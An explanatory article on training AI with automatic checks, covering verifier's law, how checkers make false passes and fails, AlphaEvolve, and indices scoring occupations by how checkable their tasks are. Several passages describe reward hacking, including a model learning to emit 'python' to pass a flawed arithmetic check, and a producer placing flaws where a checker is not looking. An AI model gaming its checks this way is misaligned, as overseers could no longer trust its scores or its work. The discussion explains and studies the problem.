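# Which economically valuable tasks can be checked cheaply and automatically

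## How automatic checks train AI systems

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains an AI model by having it attempt a task many times and scoring each attempt with a program or fixed rule. The program might run tests on code or compare a number with an answer key, so no person or other AI model has to judge the work. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have relied heavily on this method since late 2024. The gains have been most visible in mathematics and programming, where such scores are easy to obtain. Much paid work, such as giving legal advice or deciding whom to hire, has no comparable test. Whether a kind of work has a cheap automatic check, or could get one, therefore affects how soon AI systems will learn to do it. In July 2025, the AI researcher Jason Wei described this connection as a "verifier's law", which states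 that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is.

### From imitation to trial and error

Language models first learn by imitation. In pretraining, the developer feeds a model a huge body of text and adjusts it to predict each token (a word or part of a word) from the ones before. Toner points out in *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026* that this pushes the model towards recreating patterns in text written mostly by people. Developers usually then train the model to imitate worked examples. Both stages require someone to supply good answers first. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's account of how it trained a model of that name, adds that human solutions often leave out the reflection and double-checking that a model would benefit from copying, and that they limit its performance to what the examples contain.

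Reinforcement learning requires a way to tell good attempts from bad ones, but nobody has to write example answers. The model attempts a problem, a check scores the attempt, and the training program adjusts the model so that high-scoring attempts become more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a mathematics problem and two reach the right answer. The check gives those two a reward of 1 and the other six a reward of 0, so the mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25. The training program then weights each attempt by its reward minus the mean, called the "advantage", which is +0.75 for a pass and −0.25 for a failure. It raises the probability of the tokens in the passing attempts and lowers the probability of the tokens in the failed ones, in proportion to the size of these weights. On similar problems, the model's later attempts should resemble the two successful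 ones a little more.

Subtracting the mean compares each attempt with the model's current average on that problem. If seven of eight attempts pass, each pass gets a weight of only +0.125. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing, so problems are useful for training only if the model solves them some of the time.

DeepSeek's procedure, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), also divides each weight by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In this example, the standard deviation is 0.43, so the weights become +1.73 and −0.58. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that a later variant drops this division because it can make training unstable on very easy or very hard problems, where nearly all the rewards are the same and the standard deviation is therefore small. If only one attempt in eight passes, it gets a weight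 of 2.65, compared with 1 for each passing attempt when half the group passes.

DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the version that learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone, for 10,400 steps. At each step, the model made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts, all of which were checked. During training, its accuracy on AIME 2024, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

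The method spread quickly. OpenAI introduced o1, the model that popularized the term "reasoning model", in September 2024. The phrase "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), an openly published training recipe released that November. It adapted the existing procedure for learning from human preferences, replacing the learned model of those preferences with a function that verifies the answer. DeepSeek's paper followed in January 2025. According to *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies by Gupta and Joshi (October 2026), the method underpins most open reasoning models. Hu, Zhu and colleagues found in *Breaking Barriers* (2025) that the gains carry over unevenly to other kinds of work, so it matters a good deal which tasks have checks of their own.

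### Kinds of check, and how they go wrong

A check, or verifier, is any procedure that takes an attempt at a task and returns a verdict or score. It can accept a bad attempt (a false pass) or reject a good one (a false fail). Checks range from purely mechanical ones to those that rely on someone's judgement, and they differ in cost per verdict and in which error they tend to make.

The cheapest automatic check uses a program to extract the model's final answer and compare it with an answer key. *JURY-RL* (2026), which timed several checks in the same training set-up, counts no added verification time for this one. Its typical error is a false fail, which means rejecting a correct answer. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025), the checker rejected 0.028672 as the answer to a probability problem because the key gave the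 same number as 448/15625. Over 500 problems, that checker made 52 false fails and no false passes, where a wrong answer is accepted. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three popular checkers and found that more than 99% of the answers they accepted were correct, but that they rejected 14% of correct answers on average, and more when the answers came from stronger models. False passes do occur, mainly through lucky guesses. DeepSeek's training data included 22,000 science questions with four to eight options each, on which blind guessing would succeed between one time in eight and one time in four. A lucky guess counts as an error only if the reward is supposed to measure the reasoning rather than the answer.

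The usual check for code is a test suite, a set of conditions that a correct program must meet when it runs. Checking a short program takes seconds, and *Code-A1* (2026) stops every run after ten seconds. Changes to a large existing codebase take longer to check. *Dockerless* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2026) measured 41 to 180 seconds per verdict, depending on the kind of check, compared with 2,308 seconds for the attempt being checked. Most of the work comes before the first verdict, because someone has to build a working copy of the software with everything it depends on, find the relevant tests and write the scripts that run them. Many private and older codebases lack adequate tests. Test suites tend to produce false passes, since they catch only the mistakes their writers anticipated. Gupta and Joshi report that when researchers expanded the tests in HumanEval, a standard set of short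 programming problems, 80-fold, measured pass rates fell by as much as 28.9%. False fails occur when defective tests reject a correct program.

A proof checker verifies every step of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean. In *JURY-RL*, this added about 200 seconds to a training step of 128 questions, or roughly 1.5 seconds per question, and less later as stored results accumulated. Proofs that a program meets its specification can take longer to check. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) allowed 30 or 90 seconds per check, depending on the language. A correct program gets a false fail if its verification runs out of time. False passes come from translating the problem into formal language, because the checker certifies only the formal statement, which may not match the intended problem.

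Some work produces an outcome that an instrument or program can measure, such as how fast a piece of code runs. Checking the work then takes as much time and money as producing that outcome. Toner describes two cases. Whether a reaction pathway will synthesize a given substance has a definite answer, but finding it requires real experiments. A poem that must fit set constraints has no single right answer, but it is easy to check against them. Noise causes both false passes and false failures in such checks. For example, slow code can look fast on an idle machine, and a sound recipe can fail because of a bad batch of reagent.

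Where there is nothing to run or measure, developers can write a rubric (a list of criteria, usually weighted) and have another language model score the work against it. Such AI judges are fairly quick. In *JURY-RL*, one that judged mathematical answers without a rubric added about 80 seconds per step. But AI judges tend to pass work that should fail. On the same 500 problems where the rule-based checker made no false passes, an AI judge made 168 false passes and 81 false fails. Gupta and Joshi found the same tendency with rubrics, though at lower rates. Measured against a panel of stronger models, a weak judge had 19.8% false passes and 4.4% false fails on science rubrics.

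The remaining option is to have human experts grade the work. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of AI models on work from 44 occupations, professionals compared finished deliverables without knowing who or what had produced them. Each comparison took over an hour on average to grade. Two experts agreed 71% of the time, and an automated grader agreed with the experts 66% of the time. The disagreements are hard to sort into false passes and false fails because, for much of this work, there is no ground truth (the fact that a check tries to detect) to consult beyond expert opinion.

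### Why the price of a verdict matters

A single pass-or-fail result carries very little information. In DeepSeek's run, each attempt received only one such result, even though an attempt could be 32,768 tokens long, and later twice that. The result doesn't identify which step was good, so training needs a great many results.

At an hour each, 5.3 million verdicts would take about 2,700 people a year of full-time work. That comparison is somewhat unfair, since a person can mark a competition answer much faster than a consultant's report, but even at one minute each, the verdicts for this one training run would take about 44 working years. According to Toner, a model with human graders gets only as many attempts as its developer can pay for, and harder tasks need more specialized graders. With an automatic check, the number of attempts is limited mainly by computing power. DeepSeek ran its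 rule-based scoring while the model generated new attempts, so most of the scoring time did not delay training. Scoring with a learned model adds little compared with using human graders. *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (2026) reports that it lengthened a training step by about 8%, against under 1% for a simple measure of text overlap.

A cheap check also has to be accurate enough to be useful. In the worked example, if the check wrongly passes one of the six failures, the mean rises to 0.375 and the bad attempt gets the same weight, +0.625, as the two good ones. If it wrongly fails one of the two good attempts, the mean drops to 0.125 and the rejected attempt gets a weight of only −0.125. A false pass therefore does more harm than a false fail on a problem that the model mostly fails, and the reverse is true on a problem that it mostly solves. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) reports that false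 passes were often the more damaging error in experiments too. According to its analysis, a noisy check is useful only if it passes a larger share of good attempts than of bad ones. A check that passes 90% of good attempts and 20% of bad ones has a margin of 0.7, the difference between the two rates, and its errors mostly just slow learning. At a margin of zero the model learns nothing, and below zero it gets worse.

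Training can still work well when the automatic check makes random errors. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) added random errors to the verdicts on short programming tasks. At error rates up to 20%, the final score stayed within about one percentage point of the clean run, though their confidence intervals allow for larger losses. Systematic errors can do much more damage. Gupta and Joshi describe a controlled experiment by Egashira and colleagues in which the check for an arithmetic task also passed any response containing the word "python". Accuracy ended at 0.6%, against 85.6% with a clean check, because the model learned to produce the word instead of the answer. This is reward hacking, which means getting a high score from a check without doing what the check was meant to measure. DeepSeek left learned reward models out of its reasoning training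 because of this risk. An error rate measured before training is therefore a poor predictor of the result unless one also knows whether the model can find the errors and reproduce them.

### Training, selection and acceptance

Checks remain useful after training. A model can make many attempts at the same problem and use a check to pick which one to submit. According to Toner, OpenAI's o3 model made 1,024 attempts at each problem in ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, and an undisclosed method chose among them. The model scored 88%. Checks can also help people decide whether to rely on finished work. Patwardhan and colleagues analyse a routine in which an expert reviews the model's output, asks for another version if it is inadequate, and does the task by hand if no version is good enough.

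A task can be cheap to check for one of these purposes and expensive for another. An answer key is ideal for training but doesn't help a user with a new problem, because it exists only for problems somebody has already solved. The verifier that Zeng and colleagues built has the same limit. It reads through a codebase without running it, which avoids most of the set-up work, but it needs a reference fix to compare against, and those exist only for bugs that have already been fixed. Expert review, at an hour per verdict, is too expensive for training, but it may be reasonable before accepting a document that would have taken a professional seven hours to write, the average for tasks in *GDPval*.

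The tolerable error rate also depends on how a check is used. Random mistakes partly average out over millions of training verdicts, but not for a person who accepts a single faulty contract. Selecting an answer from those that pass is particularly sensitive to wrong answers getting through. Suppose a model solves a hard problem once in 1,000 attempts, and the check accepts every right answer and 1% of wrong ones. About one right answer and ten wrong ones will pass, so a random pick from them is right about one time in 11. On an easier problem that the model solves half the time, a random pick with the same check is right about 99 times in 100.

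## The asymmetry of verification and verifier's law

Wei's post *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025) uses "asymmetry of verification" to mean the difference in effort between doing a task and checking it. Some tasks take far longer to do than to check. Wei gives the example of sudoku, where filling in the grid means trying many candidates but confirming a finished grid is trivial. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work to check as to do, because the obvious way to check the sum is to add the numbers again. Some claims take much less effort to make than to check. Anyone can propose that people should eat only bison and broccoli, but finding out whether this diet benefits a general population would take years.

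Experiments give some support to these examples. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) had language models check solutions to several kinds of problem. Sudoku was among the tasks where their accuracy as checkers was high relative to their accuracy as solvers. The paper contrasts it with matrix multiplication, where it identifies no shortcut for the checker. Wei also mentions BrowseComp, a set of questions that can require browsing hundreds of websites to answer. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025) counted the tool calls models made on similar web-research tasks. Most took fewer calls to verify than to solve, and the gap grew with difficulty.

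### Wei's five conditions and Karpathy's three

Verifier's law has two parts. The first is the claim that ease of training rises in proportion to verifiability. The second is that tasks "possible to solve and easy to verify will be solved by AI". He breaks verifiability down into five conditions:

1. Objective truth: everyone agrees on what good solutions are.
2. Speed: checking a solution takes a few seconds.
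3. Scalability: many checks can run at the same time.
4. Low noise: the verdict follows the real quality of the solution as closely as possible.
5. Continuous reward: it is easy to rank many solutions to the same problem by how good they are.

*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) proves that where there is no objective truth and people's judgements irreducibly differ, no checker that always gives the same verdict on the same work can be fully accurate. For example, if seven of ten qualified readers approve of an essay and three don't, any fixed verdict contradicts at least three of them.

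Speed and scalability can partly substitute for each other. *RLVP* (2026) reports theorem-proving experiments in which expensive graphics processors were nearly idle while ordinary processors checked each proof step. Its remedy is to run many checkers in parallel, which works even if no single check gets faster.

*Verifiability* (November 2025), an essay by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, applies a similar idea to jobs. Karpathy argues that the best predictor of computers' effect on work in the 1980s would have been whether a person could specify the task as a set of fixed rules, as with typing or bookkeeping, because programmers had to write every rule by hand. With neural networks, the developer specifies an objective and training searches for a program that meets it, so what matters is whether the result can be verified. For example, a programmer who doesn't know how to prove a theorem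 can still run a program that checks the proof.

Karpathy's conditions for practice are that the environment be resettable (the model can start a new attempt), efficient (it can make many attempts) and rewardable (an automated process scores each attempt). Wei's list doesn't include resettability, a requirement that rules out a good deal of work with other people. For example, a negotiator can't rerun a negotiation with a counterpart who has forgotten the first one. Karpathy's efficiency condition also covers the time and resources needed to make an attempt, whereas Wei considers only those needed to check it. For the large codebases in the previous section, an attempt took more than ten times as long as a check, so faster checking would barely have increased the amount of practice.

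On the other hand, Karpathy doesn't require the reward to be accurate, to reflect any agreed standard or to show degrees of success. A program that scored essays by their length would meet all three of his conditions but fail Wei's low-noise condition badly.

Neither list requires a task to have a single right answer. Toner makes this point in response to the common early description of reasoning models as good at questions with a definite answer. In Wei's terms, her example of a chemical synthesis has objective truth but is slow to check. For her constrained poem, a program can instantly confirm that it has six lines and that every word begins with "s". Toner expects the poem to suit reasoning training much better than the chemistry does, and notes that the *Tulu 3* training data already included similar tasks, such as writing an answer of a given length or avoiding certain keywords. The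 program checks only the constraints, so training against it would produce poems that obey the rules, but their quality would still be a matter of opinion.

### Preparing the check beforehand

People can make a task easier to check by doing some of the work in advance. Wei's examples are an answer key, which makes it trivial to mark a competition mathematics problem, and a thorough set of tests, which saves a reviewer from reading code line by line. Sometimes preparation helps only partly. If the task is to name a Dutch soccer player, a list of famous ones is enough to check many answers, but an obscure name still takes some work to verify.

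The benefit of this preparation depends on how often the developer reuses it. Suppose an expert spends ten hours writing tests for a program. If a model attempts that program 10,000 times during training, the expert has spent 3.6 seconds per attempt. If a customer wants the program written only once, all ten hours go toward checking one attempt.

Kim's *Rethinking Verifiability* distinguishes problems that can be checked as they stand, such as sudoku, from problems that can be checked only with "privileged information" such as an answer key. Competition mathematics problems usually need the key, and Kim argues that checking one without it can be almost as hard as solving it. For anybody who lacks the key, the contest problems on which models improved so quickly are therefore closer to the 900-digit sum than to sudoku. Training on problems with keys is worthwhile only if the skill carries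 over to problems without them.

### Testing the argument

Wei argues from the history of deep learning, in which, he says, people have managed to optimize virtually anything they could measure. He equates being able to verify solutions with being able to create a reinforcement learning environment. When a task meets his five conditions, training can take many steps with a lot of information in each, so a network learns the most. More verifiable tasks are therefore easier to train on. As evidence, he says that most of the benchmarks people have proposed for AI are easy to verify and that AI has so far solved them.

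The equivalence is too strong, because a model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail the check, as the worked example in the previous section showed. Suppose a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts. The chance that a group of eight attempts includes at least one success is 1 − 0.999⁸, or about 0.8%. The model would need 693 attempts for an even chance of at least one success. If the pass rate is zero, no number of attempts is enough, however fast and accurate the check is.

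Developers can work around this, but each method has its own requirements. Wei says in *Life lessons from reinforcement learning* that imitating worked examples helps a model reach a nonzero pass rate, after which it should learn from its own attempts. Imitation requires people who can already do the task. *RLVP* adds penalties for specific bad actions that a program can detect, so failed attempts can still receive different scores. The model then learns to avoid those actions, but this may not bring it closer to solving the problem. Rewards for partial progress can help more, but only if the model can make some progress.

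Nobody has measured the proportionality that Wei claims between verifiability and ease of training. That would require a scale for each, and his five conditions come with no weights for combining them. It would also require separating the effect of verifiability from that of other differences between tasks. Toner thinks automatic grading is the main reason that reasoning models are so good at mathematics and code, but she lists others: step-by-step thinking often helps in these fields, coding was already a lucrative use of language models, and AI companies employ plenty of programmers. There is much better support for the weaker claim that, other things being equal, a task becomes easier to train on as it becomes easier to check. This follows fairly directly from how the training works.

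Benchmarks are weak evidence for verifier's law because researchers choose them partly for being easy to check. Wei observes that virtually all the popular benchmarks of the past ten years meet his first four conditions, and that others would struggle to become popular. This leaves hardly any popular benchmarks that are hard to check for comparison. If AI had improved equally fast at every kind of task, the record of solved benchmarks would look much the same. In his advice on designing benchmarks, Wei also recalls that language models got good at summarization and translation faster than researchers could develop good evaluations for them, which is a counterexample to the law. Models evidently improved a lot at those tasks by imitating human text, without a good check.

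The claim that AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify has a different weakness. It's hard to refute, because whenever AI fails at an easily checked task, a defender can say the task wasn't possible. Factoring large numbers is the hardest case for the law, since every whole number above 1 has a prime factorization and anyone can check a proposed one by multiplying. Yet no published method is fast enough for an ordinary computer to factor the large numbers that protect encrypted messages. A model could run an existing factoring program, but it would have the same limits as that program.

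Alperen Keles, a programmer who writes about the limits of language models, argued in November 2025 that it is hard to train a model to factor numbers because checking an answer doesn't show how wrong it is. For example, 8,633 is 89 × 97. The guess 79 × 109 gives 8,611, which is off by only 22 even though both factors are wrong. The guess 89 × 101 is off by 356 but has one factor right. A model that tried to get closer to the target product would therefore often move away from the solution. In chess or programming, by contrast, comparing two attempts usually shows something about what worked. Keles concludes that the limit is "verifiable progress" rather than verifiability alone.

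Factoring therefore fails Wei's continuous-reward condition. He suggests that a developer can compensate for pass-or-fail checks by averaging results over many examples, but the average shows only how good the model is overall, not which of two failed attempts at a particular number came closer. Wei's revised post renames the law "verifier's rule" and adds that it makes no claim about how long AI would take to solve a problem. The rule is thus compatible with the continued failure to factor large numbers, but no failure by any given date could count against it.

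### Whether checking is easier than producing

One of Wei's examples is less convincing than the others. He writes that a team of engineers needs many years to code a website like Instagram, but that any layperson can quickly verify whether it works properly. A layperson can see that photos load and buttons respond, but not whether a stranger could read their private messages or whether the site would stay up with a hundred million people using it at once.

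In *Verifiability is the Limit* (2025), Keles suggests that language models are popular for building user interfaces because checking an interface is "almost literally 'looking'". Checking a web server requires preparing test inputs, sending them and comparing the responses with the expected ones. He also thinks software engineers have largely neglected to measure qualities such as performance and security. Trying out a website tests only a few of its behaviours, so it can't establish that the whole site works properly.

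Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, disagree about whether checking is generally easier than producing. The sceptics trace the belief that it is to a class of problems called NP, which are, roughly, the problems whose solutions are by definition quick to check. Outside that class, checking can be harder than producing. Writing a program that eventually stops is trivial, since one that prints a word and ends will do, but no general procedure can determine for every program whether it stops. The sceptics see the same difficulty in ordinary purchases. A buyer can easily confirm that an office chair is comfortable in the shop but may never connect it with the sore neck that develops later.

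Defenders reply that the example of the stopping program is lopsided, because the producer can choose the easiest program while the checker has to handle any program. In practice, a client who can't tell whether a program stops can ask for a simpler one, or for a proof that it stops. *Program Analysis Is Harder Than Verification*, by Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato, supports the defenders with a formal result that finding true statements about a program's behaviour is harder than checking statements already supplied. In the chair example, a buyer who misses some of the chair's faults may still find it much easier to judge than to build a better one.

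Defenders also point out that a flaw is usually quick to confirm once someone has found it, so one AI system could look for flaws in another's work. Sceptics answer that confirming one flaw doesn't rule out others, and that a producer who wants bad work accepted will put the flaws where the checker isn't looking.

The defenders have a good case about training, because a developer chooses the problems and can leave out those with unclear solutions, but this doesn't show that most valuable work can be checked easily. The point about a hostile producer also applies to training, even if the model isn't trying to deceive anyone, because training reinforces whatever passes the check, including undetected mistakes. Verifier's law can be true even if the sceptics are right, since it concerns only tasks that are easy to verify. How much it implies about the economy depends on how many such tasks there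 are.

### AlphaEvolve and Wei's forecast

Wei's main example of the asymmetry in practice is a system that Google DeepMind introduced in *AlphaEvolve* (2025). The user describes a problem and supplies a simple starting program and an evaluator, which is code that runs a candidate program and scores it. A language model rewrites some of the better-scoring programs, the evaluator scores the new versions, and the best of those go into the next round. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, mostly used the system to evolve programs that search for a solution. Each program had a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to find the best mathematical object it could. One slow call to the language model could therefore produce a program that searched millions of candidates with little compute.

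The language model doesn't learn during this process. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) explains that the discovery happens without any training on the target problem. Wei compares the process to overfitting, where a system does well on problems it has practised and badly on new ones. This does no harm here, because the only aim is to solve one valuable problem. The method doesn't need an answer key, but the problem must be checkable as it stands.

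In one of these experiments, Georgiev and colleagues looked for arrangements of cylinders in which every cylinder touches every other. Scoring an arrangement by counting the cylinders that touched would have given no credit for a near miss. A continuous reward based on the distances between the cylinders made the search faster and more successful.

Preparing such a score can take hours or months. Georgiev and colleagues needed at most a few hours on average to set up a problem, and on one simple problem they beat the published record with a few dollars' worth of calls to a language model. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people use AlphaEvolve for mathematics, describes experts who spent many months discovering the constraints and rewards that would guide AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. The choice of problems may partly explain the difference, since Georgiev and colleagues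 took theirs from the mathematical literature, and most could be restated as finding the best value of some quantity.

The same work also shows that success depends on more than how easily a result can be checked. In one experiment, AlphaEvolve searched for small sets of points with a certain geometric property and fell well short of the best known result. When the researchers reran the experiment after telling it what size was possible, it eventually found several different constructions of that size, though the problem had been just as verifiable the first time.

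In July 2025, Wei predicted that any solvable problem meeting all five of his conditions would be solved "in the next few years". The evidence so far is encouraging but mixed. Georgiev and colleagues tested AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. It matched the best known results on most of them, improved on several and fell short on others. In November 2025, they judged that it excelled at finding constructions already within reach of current mathematics but was probably the wrong tool where progress required deep new insights.

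Other researchers have since extended the approach. The open-source system in *CodeEvolve* (2025) matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine problems, and the Zarankiewicz paper used a similar search to find new bounds in combinatorics. *AgentDiscover* (2026) replaces the fixed, human-designed search loop with an agent that runs the search itself, though a verifier still does the scoring. AlphaEvolve has been generally available from Google since July 2026 (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria 2025, since updated). All this is consistent with the forecast, but little more than a year has passed, and nobody listed in advance the problems the forecast covers.

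It is also unclear what would count as solving such a problem. Wei's example of a problem that meets all five conditions is finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons with sides of length one. An evaluator can check that a packing is valid and measure the outer hexagon, so it can recognize a new record, but it can't determine whether a smaller hexagon is possible. That would require a proof covering every possible packing, and AlphaEvolve was built to find good examples instead.

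## Scoring occupations by how checkable their tasks are

Verifier's law does not establish how many jobs consist of tasks that are easy to check. Researchers who study questions like this usually start from O\*NET, a US government database that lists the tasks in each occupation. They score each task and average the scores for each occupation. Most of these scores measure "exposure", which means that AI could assist with or complete some of the work. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics cautions that exposure does not imply job losses or indicate the probability of automation.

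### The 2018 rubric

Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock produced an early version of this exercise in *What Can Machines Learn and What Does It Mean for Occupations and the Economy?* (2018), which scored 18,156 tasks on their "suitability for machine learning". Crowd workers rated 2,069 work activities on 23 equally weighted factors, according to *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026). A few of these factors concerned measurement. The list in *The Potential Impact of AI Innovations on U.S. Occupations* (2023) includes whether a task's inputs and outputs can be machine-readable, and whether people do the task in much the same way each time, with actions that can be measured.

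Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock found that most occupations include some tasks suitable for machine learning, but that it could fully automate few occupations. The occupations' scores were close together, ranging from 2.83 to 3.91 on a scale of 1 to 5. One would expect this because averaging 23 answers, and then averaging again over an occupation's tasks, makes high and low scores cancel out.

The rubric also reflected the machine learning of its time. One question was whether many parts of the task take a second or less. Other questions, according to an MIT account of the project, were whether the task requires complex, abstract reasoning or wide-ranging conversation. Language models have since become much better at both, so a rubric like this can go out of date within a few years.

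### How the RL Feasibility Index works

The RL (reinforcement learning) Feasibility Index is the most systematic attempt to score occupations by something close to verifiability. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink introduced it in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (May 2026) and have since revised it. They estimate how feasible it would be to build an environment in which a language model could learn each of 17,951 tasks in 894 occupations. A separate language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash in the revised version, scores each task from a task description, an occupation title and a rubric.

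The scoring model first decides whether the task requires a body. If it does, the task gets a score of zero, because the index covers only environments that exist in software. Of the scored tasks, 43.9% fail this gate. The model rates the others from 1 to 10 on eight dimensions, where 10 is ideal for training:

| Dimension | A score of 1 | A score of 10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Rare experts disagree and there is nothing to inspect | A program gives a definite verdict | 5.2 |
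| Simulability | Needs live markets or real people with something at stake | Already digital and very cheap to copy | 5.6 |
| Observability | Key information is tacit or bodily | All information is available digitally | 5.8 |
| Variability | Every instance is unique | All instances have the same structure | 4.4 |
| Decision depth | Dozens of decisions, each depending on earlier ones | A single step | 5.4 |
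| Feedback | Rare, late and only about the whole | Immediate, at every step | 5.9 |
| Tool access | Complex graphical software with no scripting | Text, code or another machine interface | 6.6 |
| Output | Nothing tangible | A self-contained product that can be graded alone | 6.6 |

The index for a task is

(mean of the eight scores − 1) ÷ 9 × 100,

so a task with all ones gets 0 and a task with all tens gets 100. The average for tasks that pass the gate is 52.0. An occupation's score is the average for its tasks, weighted by how important O\*NET rates each one. The weights hardly matter, since the weighted and unweighted occupation scores correlate at 0.9995.

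Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink instruct the model to consider who is doing the task. Preparing reports, for example, should score higher for a statistical assistant, who formats tables of numbers, than for a chief sustainability officer, who weighs qualitative evidence and other people's views. They also ask it to count checking methods that are plausible within five years, including AI judges and rubrics. A task can therefore score high only because somebody could write a good rubric for it, even if it has no verifiable reward in the strict sense of a program or fixed rule.

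### Which occupations score high and low

Computer and mathematical occupations have the highest average score, at 56.1, followed by office and administrative support at 53.2 and business and finance at 50.4. In the first version, which used an older Gemini model, office support scored higher than computer work (49.2 versus 47.1), so small differences between groups aren't reliable. Data entry keyers scored highest of all occupations in that version, at 71.0, followed by correspondence clerks and proofreaders. In the revised version, 47 occupations score zero. In the first, those scoring zero included dishwashers, stonemasons and carpenters' helpers, whose tasks all failed the gate.

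The index peaks in the eighth of ten wage groups and at mid-level seniority. Executives score lowest of all seniority levels. The best-paid tenth of workers still score higher than the worst-paid tenth, probably because so much low-paid work is physical.

Verification has the second-lowest average score of any dimension, at 5.2, after variability. The tasks that pass the gate are ones a computer could do without a body. At least a quarter of them score 3 or less on verification, which means the scoring model rates them as hard to check.

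### Comparison with exposure to language models

Eloundou, Manning and colleagues published the best-known exposure measure in *Science* in 2024. For each task, annotators judged whether a language model could at least halve the time needed without loss of quality. In the main version, a task scores 1 if the model could do this alone, 0.5 if it would need additional software and 0 otherwise.

Across all occupations, this measure and the RL Feasibility Index correlate at 0.912, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. When Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink removed the tasks that failed the physical gate, the correlation fell to 0.379, so much of the original agreement came from physical work scoring low on both measures. Some of the fall may be statistical, since correlations tend to shrink when the range of scores narrows. But with exposure ratings made by people instead of GPT-4,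 removing those tasks lowered the correlation from 0.854 to −0.102. For digital work, whether a language model saves time on a task seems to be a poor guide to whether a model could easily be trained on it. The difference between 0.379 and −0.102 also suggests that two language models may score tasks alike partly because they have the same scoring tendencies.

With the physical tasks included, most occupations fall on the same side of the median on both measures. Of 888 occupations with data on workers, 48 are above the median on RL feasibility but below it on exposure, and 48 are the reverse. These 96 occupations account for about 8.2 million of the 93.7 million positions in the data, which come from public professional profiles.

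The occupations that move up are mostly monitoring and control jobs, such as power plant and gas plant operators, air traffic controllers and railroad conductors. These jobs involve little text, so a language model saves little time. But their outcomes can be verified, workers choose from a fixed set of actions, and instruments give immediate feedback. Their higher ranking makes sense as a claim about training, but less so as a forecast that AI will take over the jobs. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) warns that a task that seems suitable for AI may in practice depend on physical access, real-time interaction or responsibility for the consequences. All three plausibly apply to running a power plant. The index also excludes conventional control software, which may already do the most checkable parts of such jobs.

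Chief executives, musicians and microbiologists move down. The success of an executive or a musician is partly a matter of opinion, and their working environments are hard to simulate. Microbiologists score low partly because laboratory work is physical, so it fails the gate and scores zero. An occupation can therefore have a low overall score and still have many tasks that are easy to train on. Suppose half of a microbiologist's tasks are physical and score zero, while the other half score 60. The average is 30, the same as for a fully digital occupation in which every task scores 30. The microbiologist's digital tasks may be easy to train on, while the other occupation has hardly any that are.

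Removing the physical tasks expands the group with high exposure and low RL feasibility to 150 occupations, only 16 of which were in it before. Research, engineering and writing occupations now dominate the group, including physicists, editors and authors. This list is more informative about verifiability than the original because the work is almost entirely digital, yet its output is still hard to check or simulate. Plant operators and similar jobs remain in the group with low exposure and high feasibility, so their position depends less on how the index treats physical work.

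### Averages and missing conditions

Because the index averages eight dimensions, a high score on one can make up for a low score on another. A task that scores 1 on verification and 9 on everything else has a total of 64 and a mean of 8, so its index is (8 − 1) ÷ 9 × 100 = 77.8. That is well above 56.9, the most that three-quarters of all scored tasks get. If the task also scored 9 on verification, its index would be 88.9, only 11.1 points higher.

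This contradicts how the training works. If a check can't distinguish good attempts from bad ones, the model learns nothing, even if the simulation is easy to run and the tools are convenient. If the lowest dimension set the score, the same task would get zero.

This example is extreme, and consistent scoring should prevent it, because the definition of a 1 on verification includes having nothing to inspect, which rules out a 9 on output. But less extreme cases cause the same problem. Suppose a task scores 2 on verification, 2 on output and 3 on feedback, and 8 on the other five dimensions. The first three are the most closely related to whether a usable check exists, yet the task still gets 54.2, slightly above the average for tasks that pass the gate.

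Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink give verifiability and simulability equal weight because, they argue, a perfectly verifiable task that nobody can simulate is no more suitable for training than one that is easy to simulate but impossible to verify. That is a good reason to treat the two dimensions alike, but it doesn't justify averaging them. If either gap is enough to prevent training, a low score on either dimension should be enough to make the overall score low. Their appendix describes simulability as a prerequisite, yet a low simulability score only reduces the average.

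Averaging does less harm in practice than these examples suggest, because tasks that score high on one dimension usually score high on the others. A single common factor accounts for 69% of the variation in the scores. Work that is easy to verify may also tend to be easy to simulate and observe, or a general impression of the task may influence every score, since the scoring model rates all eight dimensions in one response. The data don't show which explanation is right. Tool access, however, is nearly unrelated to the other dimensions, so it can raise the score of a task done entirely in text even if nobody can tell whether the text is good.

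Other researchers have used rules in which one barrier is enough to block automation. *The atomic structure of work* (2026) combines a rating of technical capability with a rating of business risk, and a high enough risk rules out automation regardless of capability. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga (2026), in *Measuring AI's Economic Reach*, rate tasks separately on cognitive complexity, physical requirements and regulation, and treat the highest barrier as the limiting one. They estimate that 40.2% of US labour time goes to tasks that clear all three. Neither index measures how easily the output can be checked.

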